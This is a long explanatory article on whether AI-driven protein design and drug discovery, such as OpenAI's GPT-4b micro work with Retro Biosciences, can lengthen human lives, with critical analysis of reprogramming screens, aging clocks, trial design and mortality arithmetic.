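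SOX2 and KLF4, the two factors that the companies chose, are awkward targets for many other design tools, which start from a shape and look for a sequence that folds into it. Most of SOX2 and KLF4 has no fixed shape. Each has a compact part that binds DNA and long, flexible regions that briefly interact with many partner proteins. GPT-4b micro was trained mostly on sequences without structures and can handle flexible proteins as well as rigid ones. The drawback is that it doesn't explain its suggestions, and The Decoder's *OpenAI's new GPT-4b micro model optimizes proteins for longevity research* notes that the team wasn't sure how the model arrived at them.

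Larger versions of the model, trained on more data, did predictably better on computer benchmarks. But OpenAI warns that such benchmarks are often a poor guide to whether a protein model is useful, so it wanted Retro's laboratory to test the designs.

### The two screens

SOX2 has 317 amino acids and KLF4 has 513. With 20 choices at each position, the number of possible pairs has more than 1,000 digits. Biologists usually improve proteins by directed evolution, in which they change a few positions at a time and keep the changes that work better, so the results never differ much from the original protein. OpenAI cites an academic group that tested a few thousand mutants of SOX2 and found a handful with three changes each that worked modestly better.

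Retro's scientists first built a system for testing many candidates. They put reprogramming factors into human fibroblasts, which are cells from skin and connective tissue, and measured how many went on to carry two molecules typical of stem cells: SSEA-4, which appears early in reprogramming, and TRA-1-60, which appears late. They tested the system with the natural factors and some SOX2 variants they had designed by hand, then used GPT-4b micro to design a diverse set of new variants, which they named RetroSOX.

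More than 30% of the model's designs outperformed natural SOX2, even though they differed from it by over 100 amino acids on average, about a third of the protein. In conventional screens, hit rates are typically below 10%. This is better evidence of the model's skill than the more famous 50-fold figure, because changing a third of a protein at random would almost certainly ruin it. The result may be a little less remarkable than it sounds, because the part of SOX2 that binds DNA makes up only about a quarter of the protein, and flexible regions generally tolerate changes better. OpenAI does not report where in the protein the changes fell.

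Retro held the KLF4 designs to a higher standard by comparing them with the best cocktails from the SOX2 screen. Fourteen did better, a hit rate of nearly 50%, which implies about 30 designs in all. OpenAI contrasts this with an earlier attempt in which experts changed single amino acids in KLF4 and got one hit out of 19. OpenAI is probably referring to a 2021 study by Borisova and colleagues, listed by the Japanese institute RIKEN BRC. The study found KLF4 variants that made reprogramming faster and more stable.

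The gap between one in 19 and 14 in about 30 is too large to be luck. But the comparison wasn't controlled, because two laboratories ran different tests and defined a hit differently. OpenAI researcher John Hallman told MIT Technology Review that the model's suggestions seemed better "across the board" than what the scientists had managed alone. To measure how much better, Retro would have had to give its own experts the same number of attempts and the same equipment.

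### Fifty times what?

Retro then combined the best RetroSOX and RetroKLF variants with natural OCT4 and MYC. In three independent experiments, far more fibroblasts showed both early and late markers than with the natural cocktail, and the late markers appeared several days sooner. On day 10, the researchers found abundant levels of the late markers TRA-1-60 and NANOG in the cells with the redesigned proteins, but could not detect either marker in the cells with the natural proteins.

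This makes "50-fold" hard to interpret. A fold-change is one number divided by another, so if no cell in the comparison group has the marker, the divisor is zero and the ratio is undefined. Researchers then need a stand-in for zero, such as the lowest level their instrument can detect, and the ratio depends on which stand-in they choose. A comparison group with very few positive cells is almost as much of a problem. Suppose a scientist checks 2,000 cells from each group, and the true rates are 0.1% in the comparison group and 5% in the other. The comparison group should have about two positive cells and the other about 100, but by chance the comparison group could easily have one or four. The measured difference would then be about 100-fold or 25-fold. OpenAI's text gives the ratio but not the two percentages.

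The choice of day also matters, because the natural factors can take three weeks or more, so day 10 is less than halfway through. If two cocktails both end up converting 5% of cells, one by day 10 and the other by day 21, the faster one will look far better on day 10, but there will be no difference by day 21. Retro's data are therefore good evidence that the redesigned proteins work faster, but weaker evidence about how many more stem cells a laboratory would have at the end.

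To check that it was getting more than stray markers, Retro stained the cells on day 10 for alkaline phosphatase, an enzyme typical of stem cells. Whole colonies took up the stain.

Biologists had already achieved a gain of about the same size without a language model. MacCarthy, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Highly cooperative chimeric super-SOX induces naive pluripotency across species*, built hybrids of Sox2 and its relative Sox17 by swapping segments between them. Changing one amino acid, at position 61, made Sox2 bind Oct4 more firmly when both were on DNA. Their best hybrid, SOX2-17, combined that change with Sox17's longer and more powerful tail. In human fibroblasts, 8.9% of cells reprogrammed with SOX2-17, compared with 0.16% with natural SOX2, a 56-fold difference. The team counted colonies that carried TRA-1-60, a more demanding test than counting individual cells with a marker,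 and published both percentages.

SOX2-17 also worked in mice, monkeys, cows and pigs, and it let the researchers make stem cells from patients with Parkinson's disease whose cells had resisted an earlier method. The paper appeared online in December 2023, about the time Retro approached OpenAI. In its report, OpenAI mentions 15 years of work on hybrid SOX proteins, but only to point out how few amino acids in them are new. The report includes no direct comparison with SOX2-17, so nobody outside the two companies can tell which is better. The two approaches might work together, since Retro also improved KLF4.

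Other scientists can get the DNA for making SOX2-17 from Addgene, a nonprofit that distributes such material to laboratories. Addgene's *pCXLE-SOX2-17-p2a-KLF4 Citations* lists a 2025 paper by another group that used it to make two stem-cell lines from patients born with severe spinal defects. For Retro's proteins, no scientific paper or independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026. In January 2025 The Decoder cautioned that scientists could not verify the results until the companies published them. The August report describes the work in some detail and states the hope that others can replicate it, but it omits the sequences needed to make the proteins. OpenAI has not made GPT-4b micro broadly available either. OpenAI writes that replication has validated the finding, but it is referring to the partners' own repeats with other donors, cell types and delivery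 methods.

### Cells from older donors

The most useful of those repeats changed both the delivery method and the cell type. The first experiments had used viruses to carry the genes into cells, and some viruses insert themselves permanently into a cell's DNA, which is a cancer risk. This time Retro delivered the factors as mRNA, a temporary copy of a gene. It also switched from fibroblasts to mesenchymal stromal cells, which can form bone, cartilage and fat, and took them from three donors over 50.

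Within seven days, more than 30% of the cells showed both SSEA-4 and TRA-1-60, and by day 12 many colonies had formed that looked like ordinary stem cells. More than 85% of the cells had switched on their own copies of important stem-cell genes. That matters because a cell full of delivered SOX2 can look like a stem cell while its own genes remain off, and it would probably revert once the mRNA ran out.

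The 30% isn't directly comparable with the figure of less than 0.1% that OpenAI gives for the natural factors. The lower figure is for cells that complete the process, while the 30% is for cells that had started to show markers. The delivery method also has a large effect. Biologists have known since 2010 that mRNA converts far more cells than the older viral methods, even with natural factors. OpenAI says the results consistently beat benchmarks from stem-cell lines that contract laboratories had made with standard factors. It doesn't give those benchmarks or report that Retro tested the natural factors alongside in cells from the same donors.

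Retro also checked the quality of the stem cells. They could develop into all three tissue layers that an embryo forms, which is the standard test of pluripotency. The team grew several lines, each from a single cell, through repeated rounds of division and found normal chromosomes. This check is necessary because stem cells often pick up genetic damage in culture, and a therapy made from damaged cells could cause tumors. But it only reveals large changes, such as a missing or rearranged piece of a chromosome. Finding a single-letter mutation in a cancer gene requires DNA sequencing.

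### The DNA-damage test

The work described so far concerned making stem cells, and only one experiment in the report looked directly at a sign of aging. Retro's scientists gave fibroblasts doxorubicin, a chemotherapy drug that breaks DNA. They then gave some of the cells the natural Yamanaka factors and others a cocktail that included redesigned versions. A third group got only a fluorescent protein that should have no effect. The scientists then stained the cells for γ-H2AX, a chemically marked protein that builds up around breaks in DNA. A weaker γ-H2AX signal suggests fewer unrepaired breaks.

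The cells with redesigned factors glowed less. For the variant RS4, the p-value was 0.03 compared with the fluorescent protein and 0.04 compared with the natural factors. For another variant, RS5, the p-value was 0.01 compared with the fluorescent protein, and OpenAI lists no p-value compared with the natural factors.

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the treatment had no effect. Scientists usually treat a p-value below 0.05 as significant, but that threshold is too lenient when they make several comparisons. Two variants and two control groups allow four comparisons. If none of the treatments had any effect and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would be 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. A simple correction divides 0.05 by the number of comparisons, which lowers the threshold to 0.0125. Only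 the comparison between RS5 and the fluorescent protein has a p-value below that, and it can't show that redesigned factors are better than natural ones.

OpenAI nevertheless concludes that its cocktail reduces DNA damage more effectively than the original factors. The evidence is a single p-value of 0.04, which makes the result worth following up but not much more. The glow could also be weaker for another reason, such as the most badly damaged cells dying before anyone measured them. A burst of damage from a chemotherapy drug is also a rough model of aging, in which damage builds up over decades.

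### From a dish to a body

Retro and OpenAI showed that a language model can design proteins that turn human cells in a dish into stem cells faster than the natural versions. Better stem cells are useful in their own right because laboratories grow them into tissue to study disease, and companies hope to turn them into replacement cells for patients.

Rejuvenating a living person is a different task, because partial reprogramming has to stop before cells lose their identity, and in Retro's main screens success meant that cells had lost theirs. A stronger cocktail might rejuvenate old cells faster, leaving less time for harm. It might equally push them past the safe point sooner, which is a concern because even the natural factors have killed mice within days. To find out, Retro would need to stop the process partway and measure both the cells' biological age and how much of their identity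 they had kept. The published experiments did not include this test or any animals, and they used MYC, the cancer-linked factor that other groups leave out.

It isn't publicly known whether Retro uses the redesigned proteins in its own drug programs. According to Contrary Research, the company began its first human trial in December 2025, less than a year after the discovery, and a new drug normally takes several years to reach that stage. The proteins would fit better with Retro's planned cell therapies, which require a steady supply of good stem cells.

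### Other experiments with AI in aging biology

A different kind of model has produced a result in living animals. A team led by the Harvard geneticist George Church, working with a research group in Spain, trained a machine-learning model to estimate a skin cell's age from the activity of its genes. They then gave fibroblasts extra copies of a small set of genes that seemed likely to affect aging, and used the model to see which gene made old cells look youngest. They wanted an alternative to the Yamanaka factors, which raise concerns about safety and effectiveness in living animals, according to the abstract of *Transcriptomic reprogramming screen identifies SRSF1 as a central regulator of aging and lifespan*.

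The winner was SRSF1, a gene that helps cells process RNA. Harvard Medical School's *New Screening Platform Helps Identify Genes With Tissue-Rejuvenation Potential* (October 2026) reports that extra SRSF1 reduced senescence, inflammation and problems with protein turnover in cells. Aging mice that received the gene lived 14% longer.

This result is closer to the goal of the longevity sector than anything in the OpenAI report, because the mice lived longer. Measuring survival also doesn't require a biological-age clock, so the result avoids Amodei's worry that a drug could improve such a measure without improving health. The problem is harder to avoid in people. Six protein-based clocks showed a younger biological age in a trial of the lung drug rentosertib, but Garth (2026), in *Rentosertib puts aging clocks to the clinical test*, points out that researchers still have to separate any effect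 on aging from the effect of treating the disease. Clocks that predict death as well as age may be a better guide. Mass General Brigham announced a set of these for mammals in 2026, based on gene activity.

A gain of 14% is good, but not unusual. In 2009, American researchers reported that rapamycin, a drug chosen without AI, extended the lifespan of female mice by 14% and of male mice by 9% when started late in life. The two studies may not have measured lifespan in the same way, so the comparison is loose. Machine learning contributed a new target here, but there is no sign yet that the targets it finds are more powerful than the old ones.

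NewLimit has a harder search problem than Church's team because it is looking for sets of genes that work together. Humans have about 1,600 transcription factors, which make roughly 680 million possible sets of three, too many for any laboratory to test. NewLimit's *In silico design of reprogramming payloads* describes a model called Ambrosia, which uses what a protein language model has learned about each factor to predict which sets will move a cell towards a desired state. NewLimit's scientists test a batch, feed the results back into the model, and use it to help choose the next batch.

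The benchmark measures, in part, how many successful sets a model finds in a given number of rounds. This measures speed more directly than OpenAI's hit rates do, and other companies could usefully copy it. But a set counts as successful if it produces the cell state that the scientists asked for, so the benchmark can't show whether a cell in that state would help an old liver.

Some groups make substantial progress with little AI. In *Turning Back the Clock*, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco compared gene activity in young and aged fibroblasts and identified transcription factors that could account for the differences. They then used CRISPR to raise or lower those factors one at a time and measured the effects cell by cell. NIH's *Manipulating gene activity to reverse aging* (2026), which describes work of this kind, reports that altering transcription factors reversed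 some effects of aging in mice. Since conventional statistics can also find promising targets, success with an AI model doesn't by itself show that the AI made the difference.

### How much time does this save?

The whole project took about a year from Retro's first approach to the 50-fold result, including the time to build the model. The companies spent part of the next seven months on further checks before publishing. Boris Power, who leads research partnerships at OpenAI, said of the Retro work that "problems that once took years can shift in days", which may well be true of choosing which proteins to test.

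The overall gain depends on how much of the work AI can take over. Suppose that choosing candidates takes up a share *f* of a project's time, and that AI makes this part *s* times faster. The whole project then becomes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*).

If choosing candidates takes a quarter of a project's time and AI does it 100 times faster, the whole project goes about 1.3 times faster. Making the AI another thousand times faster would barely change that. To speed up a whole project tenfold, as Dario Amodei expects for biology in general, AI would have to take over work that now fills at least 90% of the time, including much of the laboratory work.

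Better guesses can also reduce the number of experiments, which saves a laboratory some money but hardly any time. At a hit rate of 10%, a laboratory must test 29 candidates to have a 95% chance of finding at least one that works, while at 30% it needs only nine. Both numbers fit on a standard 96-well plate, and the cells need the same ten days. The main benefit of GPT-4b micro was that it reached designs that directed evolution would probably never have found.

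Testing in mice is different, because each candidate needs dozens of animals and years of care. A team that can test only three treatments at once would save years if it could use a model to pick the right three out of 30. None of the AI results above shows that a model can do this. Church's team found one gene that worked, but to learn its algorithm's hit rate in mice, it would have to test many of the other high-scoring genes too.

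OpenAI has begun to work on the laboratory stage as well. *GPT-5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how GPT-5 proposed experiments for an automated laboratory run by the biotech company Ginkgo Bioworks, received the results and planned the next round. The system cut the cost of making protein outside living cells by 40%. These reactions finish within hours, so the model could learn from many rounds quickly. An aging experiment that takes ten days per round allows about 36 rounds a year if the laboratory runs them one after another, however capable the model and robots are.

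Researchers may no longer need to spend months building a special model for each problem. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* reported that its general models can design proteins by reasoning and writing code, and laboratory tests found evidence that some of their designs bound to five different targets. Binding to a target is simpler than reprogramming a cell, so this doesn't show that GPT-6 could match GPT-4b micro on SOX2. More laboratories also have access to such tools now. Retro had GPT-4b micro largely to itself, but OpenAI opened its life-sciences model to eligible organizations around the world in September 2026, according to its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5*.

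More and better suggestions will lengthen the queue for animal tests unless laboratories expand. A mouse lives for two to three years, so a team that began a full lifespan study in December 2026 would get its last results around 2029. Researchers can shorten the wait by starting with old animals, as Church's team did with SRSF1, but then they learn less about how the treatment would work if started in middle age.

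## Would faster discoveries lengthen lives?

A drug that AI helps to find won't lengthen anyone's life until it has passed its trials, reached patients and lowered their chance of dying. Fairly simple arithmetic shows how far that chance has to fall.

From about the age of 30, a person's yearly risk of death doubles roughly every eight years. The actuary Benjamin Gompertz described this pattern in 1825, and it still holds well until very old age. Halving everyone's risk therefore has about the same effect as making everyone eight years younger. Adding *n* years to people's lives requires death rates to fall at every adult age by a factor of 2 to the power of *n*/8.

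If the risk of death doubles with every eight years of age, adding ten years to life expectancy requires dividing that risk at every age by about 2.4. Adding 70 years, which would bring life expectancy in rich countries to roughly the 150 that Dario Amodei has forecast, requires dividing it by about 430. An 80-year-old American's chance of dying within a year would fall from around 5% to about 0.01%, close to the risk a ten-year-old faces now. The factor for 70 years depends heavily on the doubling time (it is about 1,000 if risk doubles every seven years and 220 if it doubles every nine), but medicine has never come close to even the smallest of these reductions in adults.

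Curing a single disease would add little to life expectancy. Cancer causes about one in five American deaths, so abolishing it would cut death rates by a fifth and add 2.6 years by the same formula. Published estimates are closer to three years, because cancer causes a larger share of deaths in late middle age than among the very old. On Bostrom's simple formula, three extra years would justify at most a 7% risk of catastrophe. Heart disease, cancer and Alzheimer's together cause a little under half of American deaths. If all three disappeared and nothing else changed, people would gain about seven years, a tenth of the increase needed for a lifespan of 150.

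Slowing aging itself would do far more. Suppose a drug made the risk of death double every 16 years instead of every eight. Someone who took it from the age of 30 would not face the risk of today's 80-year-old until 130, and someone who started at 60 would not face it until 100.

### Why life expectancy is rising more slowly

S. Jay Olshansky, who opposed Aubrey de Grey's predictions in 2004, published a study with colleagues in *Nature Aging* in October 2024. They examined death rates from 1990 to 2019 in the countries where people live longest and found that gains in life expectancy had slowed. They defined "radical life extension" as a gain of 0.3 years per calendar year, roughly the pace the United States kept up through the 20th century, as the physician Peter Attia points out. They also thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would ever reach 100.

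AFAR, an aging research charity whose board recently included Olshansky, called the paper strong evidence that the past century's dramatic rise in life expectancy has ended. Much of the reason is that rich countries have already prevented most early deaths, so further gains have to come from old people. Saving an 85-year-old adds perhaps six years to one life, compared with about 80 for a newborn.

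*Cohort mortality forecasts indicate signs of deceleration in life expectancy gains*, a 2025 study, compares the life expectancy of cohorts, meaning people born in the same year. In the leading countries, each cohort born between 1900 and 1938 lived about 0.46 years longer than the one before. For people born between 1939 and 2000, the forecast gain is 37 to 52% lower. Doubling the expected future improvement in death rates raised the gain from 0.2 to 0.32 years per cohort, still well below the earlier 0.46. So an AI that only doubled the speed of medical progress might not restore the gains of the early 20th century. Amodei expects a tenfold speed-up, which could have a larger effect if death rates improved correspondingly.

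Other demographers think this pessimism is premature. Dmitri Jdanov and Domantas Jasilionis replied to Olshansky in the same journal that optimistic scenarios deserve consideration too, according to the Max Planck Institute for Demographic Research's *The Debate on the Limits of Human Life Extension Continues* (2024). *Potential and challenges for sustainable progress in human longevity*, from January 2026, notes that lives are still getting longer in northern Italy, Switzerland and parts of Spain. In the 1960s many experts believed that death rates had little further to fall, but better prevention and treatment of heart disease then brought them down again. People have also outlived several upper limits that researchers had proposed for human lifespan.

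This is a good reason to distrust any fixed ceiling, though it doesn't mean another breakthrough is due. Olshansky's group considered radical life extension implausible this century *unless* someone markedly slows biological aging. The longevity sector makes the same argument for targeting aging instead of one disease at a time.

Faster drug discovery would not have prevented all of the slowdown in European life expectancy gains. In *Changing life expectancy in European countries 1990–2021*, every country except Norway had slower gains after 2011. Progress against high blood pressure and cholesterol slowed in many of them, even though cheap drugs for both already existed, and people kept getting heavier. Norway, Sweden and Denmark did better than most with the same medicines available.

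### Which steps AI shortens

In 2010, Steven Paul and colleagues at the drug maker Eli Lilly estimated how long each stage of drug development takes and how many candidates get through it. The middle columns of the table use their figures, which are old but still a reasonable guide.

| Stage | Usual time | Candidates that pass | What AI can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a target | Varies widely | Not estimated | Search genetic and protein data quickly |
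| Designing a drug and testing it in cells and animals | 5.5 years | 35% | Cut the time by half or more |
| Phase 1 trials, mainly for safety | 1.5 years | 54% | Suggest safer molecules |
| Phase 2 trials, for first signs that the drug works | 2.5 years | 34% | Help choose targets and patients |
| Phase 3 trials, which compare large groups | 2.5 years | 70% | Help find patients and analyze data |
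| Approval | 1.5 years | 91% | Help prepare and check documents |
| Proof that people live longer | Several years more | No drug for aging has passed | Little, unless the drug has a large effect |

The stages from Phase 1 to approval take eight of the 13.5 years needed to develop a drug. If AI did all the earlier work overnight, development would still take eight years, which is about 1.7 times as fast.

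AI could also help by choosing drugs that fail less often. According to the Eli Lilly figures, only about 12% of drugs that enter human trials reach the market, and the worst losses come in Phase 2, when many turn out not to help patients. Jayatunga and colleagues found in 2024 that 80 to 90% of AI-discovered molecules had passed Phase 1 but only about 40% had passed Phase 2. If success rates in later stages stayed the same, that would raise the overall rate from 12% to about 22%. The sample was small, but the results suggest that AI had become good at designing molecules the body tolerates and was not yet much better than people at identifying which targets matter in a sick person. Getting nearly twice as many drugs from the same number of trials would be very valuable, though the first of them would take just as long to reach the market.

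AI could also produce many more drug candidates. Testing would then hold companies back even more than it does now, because every trial needs its own patients and doctors, which AI does not supply.

Laboratory work has its own delays. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a reply to Amodei's 2024 essay, McCarty writes that the routine job of copying a piece of DNA and putting it into cells takes up to a week, and that human cells divide only about once a day. McCarty quotes the biologist Sam Rodriques, whose team spent six months discovering that a chemical from a rubber gasket was ruining an experiment. To find the problem, a robot would have had to notice an unexpected oily film.

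### Proving that people live longer

The last stage in the table is the hardest, and companies can sell a drug without reaching it. For a trial to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference in survival at the usual significance threshold, about 31/(ln *r*)² participants have to die, where *r* is the death rate on the drug divided by the rate on placebo.

A trial of a drug that cuts deaths by a fifth (*r* = 0.8) needs about 630 deaths. Roughly 2% of 70-year-olds die each year, so the trial would have to follow about 7,000 of them for five years. A trial of a drug that divides death rates by 2.4, and so adds ten years of life, needs only 42 deaths, which would take about 1,000 people and three years. Amodei is therefore right that trials can quickly confirm that a drug works if its effect is large.

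But that holds only for a drug that lowers the risk of death at once, as true rejuvenation should. A drug that slows aging would make the risk rise more slowly, so its benefit would build up over years. If it stretched the time the death rate takes to double from eight years to 16, which would be a huge success, people who started it at 70 would have a death rate only 12% lower after three years and 35% lower after ten. A three-year trial would need around 100,000 people to be likely to detect that difference, so a smaller one could miss it even though the drug worked very well.

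Researchers therefore look for outcomes that occur sooner than death. The TAME trial would give metformin, a diabetes drug, to people aged 65 to 79 without diabetes and record how long they take to develop any of several age-related diseases. Its designers proposed enrolling about 3,000 participants for six years. They began planning it more than a decade ago, but *Geroprotective Effects of Drugs Modulating Metabolic Pathways*, a 2026 review, lists it as not yet launched. Metformin is cheap and out of patent, so no company stands to make much from the result. The trial is estimated to cost tens of millions of dollars, less than Sam Altman put into Retro Biosciences, and no discovery by an AI would remove this funding obstacle.

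The trials that did take place have been disappointing. The same review covers PEARL, in which healthy adults took rapamycin intermittently. The drug did not significantly change the amount of fat around their organs, the trial's main measure, though some secondary results looked better. In a trial with 60 older women, a combination treatment meant to clear senescent cells also missed its main target, which concerned bone. Rapamycin lengthens the lives of mice quite reliably, so these results are also a reason for caution about AI-selected treatments that have so far worked only in mice.

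### Six clocks and a lung drug

Among AI-designed drugs claimed to affect aging, Insilico Medicine's rentosertib is the furthest along in human testing. Insilico's software chose the target, an enzyme named TNIK, which according to Garth is linked to scarring and to six of the hallmarks of aging. AI then helped design a molecule to block it. Insilico says it took under 30 months to get from looking for a target to dosing the first volunteer. But dosing began around the end of 2021, and the drug is still in Phase 3.

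In an earlier trial, 71 patients with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis took one of three doses of the drug or a placebo for 12 weeks. The disease scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. Patients who took 60 milligrams once a day could breathe out about 98 milliliters more air at the end than at the start, while those on placebo lost about 20. That is a promising result for a lung drug. Insilico then used blood from 42 of the patients to test whether the drug had also made them biologically younger.

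A biological-age clock of the kind Insilico used estimates a person's age from the proteins in their blood. A computer builds the clock by learning, from thousands of people's blood proteins, which combinations go with being older or dying sooner. In *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial*, Alex Zhavoronkov and his colleagues (2026) applied six such clocks, and all six gave lower ages in treated patients. Vincent (2026), in *Insilico's co-CEO hopes 'we might have a chance to stop biological aging'*, gives the average fall as about three years and the largest as six.

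The signal is probably not due to chance. Six clocks, three doses and three dates gave 54 comparisons, of which 21 were significant. When the researchers shuffled the data to see how many would be significant by chance, the average was 0.15.

It is much less clear what the clocks measured. Many proteins that differ with age also differ with illness, and these patients were very sick. Treating the disease should make their blood look younger even if they are aging as fast as before. One of the journal's peer reviewers called the findings "entirely consistent with pure disease modification". The estimated ages were also lowest at week four and had partly risen again by week 12, while patients were still taking the drug, which is hard to explain if the drug had slowed aging.

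The researchers countered that the drug might do something besides treat scarred lungs, because changes in the clocks correlated only weakly with changes in lung capacity, and the dose that helped the lungs most was not the one that moved the clocks most consistently. The reviewer replied that lung capacity is only one measure of health, so inflammation could fall without changing it, and that groups of about ten people produce noisy results. The clock study also left out patients who dropped out with severe side effects. Zhavoronkov and his colleagues toned down their claims and presented the work as a blueprint for adding clocks to ordinary drug trials, which seems right. Running the same clocks on patients taking older drugs for the disease would be a fairly direct test. If those drugs also made patients look three years younger, the case for an effect on aging would be much weaker.

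Other treatments also change clock readings. In *Individual and additive effects of vitamin D, omega-3 and exercise on DNA methylation clocks*, omega-3 supplements lowered older people's estimated age by a few months over three years, as measured by clocks that read chemical marks on DNA instead of proteins. The same trial had earlier found less cancer and less frailty among people who combined all three treatments. This kind of evidence is needed to validate clocks, but a clock can replace health outcomes in a trial only if the change in the clock accounts for the benefit rather than just accompanying it. Hair color, for example, predicts age quite well, but dyeing hair does not improve heart health. Schork, Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues (2022) add in *Does Modulation of an Epigenetic Clock Define a Geroprotector?* that the answer depends partly on what counts as a drug that slows aging.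 Fight Aging!'s *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* notes that any given clock might overstate or understate a treatment's effect, and nobody can tell in advance which.

Insilico's two chief executives expressed different levels of optimism. Feng Ren told a conference in September 2026 that "we might have a chance to stop biological aging". *Insilico’s Co-CEO Has Big Hopes* (Negrin Ochoa, 2026) reports that Zhavoronkov, who founded the company, was asked that week whether AI had brought a doubling of lifespans tantalizingly close, and called the idea "absolute nonsense". He thought it would take a decade to prove that rentosertib works against aging, if regulators approve it at all. In the most optimistic case, he said, medicine might be able to turn back a person's biological clock in the next decade or so.

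Zhavoronkov sells AI-designed drugs and would profit from bigger promises, which makes his skepticism more credible than most. His claim that no drug has ever been clinically proven to extend life is true of drugs aimed at aging in healthy people, but it is too broad for drugs in general. HIV drugs have added decades to patients' lives. Statins cut deaths from all causes by about 10% for each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL cholesterol, which under Gompertz's law of mortality would add roughly a year of life if the benefit lasts.

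### ER-100 and RTR242

Life Biosciences' ER-100, which the first patient received in April 2026, is a more direct test of rejuvenation than rentosertib. Doctors inject a virus carrying the genes for three of the Yamanaka factors into one eye of a person with glaucoma, a disease that destroys the nerve cells linking the eye to the brain. The patient then takes the antibiotic doxycycline every day for eight weeks, which keeps the added genes switched on. The hope is that failing nerve cells will start to work again, though dead ones won't come back.

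The company presented its first results to the American Academy of Ophthalmology in October. Three people had received the treatment, which appeared safe, and two showed early signs of better vision (Park, 2026, *Eye Cells May Have Been Rejuvenated for the First Time in People*). 凤凰网's *“返老还童”疗法首次用于人体！2名青光眼患者视野出现改善* (2026) adds that all three got the lowest dose and that the improvements appeared in visual field tests on day 56, around when the antibiotic course was due to end. Nobody knows yet whether the improvements will last without the antibiotic.

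Three patients are too few to settle much. People with glaucoma often score differently from one visual-field test to the next, and many do better with practice. If each patient had an even chance of a better score on a retest, two or more out of three would improve half the time. Boháč reports in *Na delší život! Miliardáři ze Silicon Valley sází na buněčné přeprogramování* that James Tsai, an eye specialist with no ties to the company, called the results very preliminary but exciting. An independent safety committee has let the company triple the dose for the next group.

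The safety result matters more at this stage because reprogramming has harmed the livers of mice. The trial will treat up to 18 people, 12 of them with glaucoma, and National Geographic reports that it could last up to five years. Tumors can take years to appear, so eight weeks without problems are only early evidence of safety. The eye was chosen partly because it is small and closed off, so success there would not show whether a whole body could be treated safely. According to Phelan, Karl Pfleger, who invests in a competitor, told MIT Technology Review that in the optimistic case the therapy solves some blindness and encourages more work.

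Retro's first drug in human trials, RTR242, is meant to restore acidity inside lysosomes, the compartments where cells break down waste, so that brain cells can clear the protein clumps typical of Alzheimer's. It does not involve reprogramming. Longevity.Technology's *Retro Bio commences first-in-human trial* describes a randomized, placebo-controlled trial in healthy volunteers in Adelaide. The trial tests safety and includes some exploratory measurements of whether cells are clearing more waste. It cannot show whether the drug helps people with Alzheimer's or lengthens life.

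As far as their developers have said, AI contributed to only one of these three treatments, rentosertib, where it helped find the target and design the drug. David Sinclair and his former student Yuancheng Ryan Lu spent more than a decade developing ER-100 from Yamanaka's discovery, and published descriptions of the therapy don't mention any use of AI. Retro worked with OpenAI on the reprogramming proteins, which are separate from its treatment.

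### How the trials could get faster

Optimists can accept nearly all of this and still argue that the bottlenecks will ease. Better measures of aging would help most, because they could shorten a ten-year trial to one year. In March 2026 the American research agency ARPA-H committed $144 million to developing such measures and testing drugs that might slow aging, according to *From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026).

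A biological-age clock may or may not show whether a drug prolongs life, and only trials that also record disease and death can settle that. Similar measures have a mixed record. In the 1990s researchers found that the amount of HIV in a patient's blood predicted illness and death, and that lowering it with drugs kept people alive. Regulators then approved new HIV drugs in months. In the 1980s, however, doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. The drugs suppressed them, but when a trial counted deaths, patients on two of the drugs were dying more than twice as often as those on placebo.

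Kurzweil and others hope to replace patients with simulations. Some trials already do this to a small extent, using models to predict how each patient would have done on placebo so that they need to recruit fewer people. Replacing the treated patients is much harder. McCarty wrote in late 2024 that nobody could reliably predict whether a gene from a common plant would work in the bacterium *E. coli*, the most studied microbe. Models have improved a lot since then, but predicting whether one gene will work in a microbe is still much easier than simulating a person with trillions of cells.

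AI seems more likely to increase the number of drugs that work the first time. If AI-discovered drugs began to pass Phase 2 as often as they pass Phase 1, companies would run far fewer failed trials, and the successful drugs would tend to have larger effects, which smaller trials could detect. This is the strongest part of Amodei's case, and researchers will be able to test it against ordinary trial records within a few years.

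Governments could also change how drugs are approved. Regulators normally approve drugs for diseases, and they don't recognize aging as one, so a company has to pick a disease first, as Insilico and Retro both did. Regulators could accept a delay in several diseases as grounds for approval, which is how TAME would work, or let companies sell a drug early on condition that they keep tracking deaths. Either change would bring treatments to patients sooner but would not make an ineffective drug work, and early sales would expose more people to any drug that turned out to be harmful.

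### Results that should change minds

The first result to come will be from the Phase 3 trial of rentosertib. If the drug fails, the best-known case of AI taking a drug from target to patient will have ended in failure, as most drug candidates do. If it succeeds, that will be good evidence that AI can help develop drugs, but hardly any that it can help slow aging. To be convinced of that, skeptics should want to see a drug that lowers aging-clock readings in older people without a serious disease and then reduces their rates of several diseases over the following years. Optimists should worry if drugs keep lowering the readings but people fall ill at the same rate.

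The most important results from ER-100 will be whether treated eyes keep improving after patients stop taking the antibiotic and whether, at the higher dose, they do better than untreated eyes. A clear improvement that lasted two years without tumors would be the first solid evidence that reprogramming can restore an old organ in a living person, but a single case of cancer could set the approach back for years.

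National death rates will be the eventual test of whether faster discoveries lengthen lives. In good decades, rich countries have cut death rates among older people by 1 or 2% a year, which adds about one to three months to life expectancy each year. Longevity escape velocity would require death rates to fall by about 8% a year at every adult age indefinitely, and a life expectancy of 150 by 2035 would require a fall of about 45% a year for a decade. If death rates among people over 65 started to fall by 4 or 5% a year in several countries, Olshansky's side would have to reconsider. The optimists should reconsider if those rates are still falling by only 1 or 2% a year in the mid-2030s, after years of AI-designed drugs.

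## Do Sam Altman's investments conflict with his role at OpenAI?

Sam Altman has a conflict of interest, in the ordinary sense of the term, because he owns shares in Retro Biosciences and runs OpenAI, which built Retro a custom AI model and publicized the results. Either the model or the publicity could raise the price of his shares, which goes up when new investors value Retro more highly than earlier ones did. Retro may need a decade or more to show that one of its drugs lengthens anyone's life, but Altman could make money from the company long before that. There is no public evidence that he used his position at OpenAI to help Retro.

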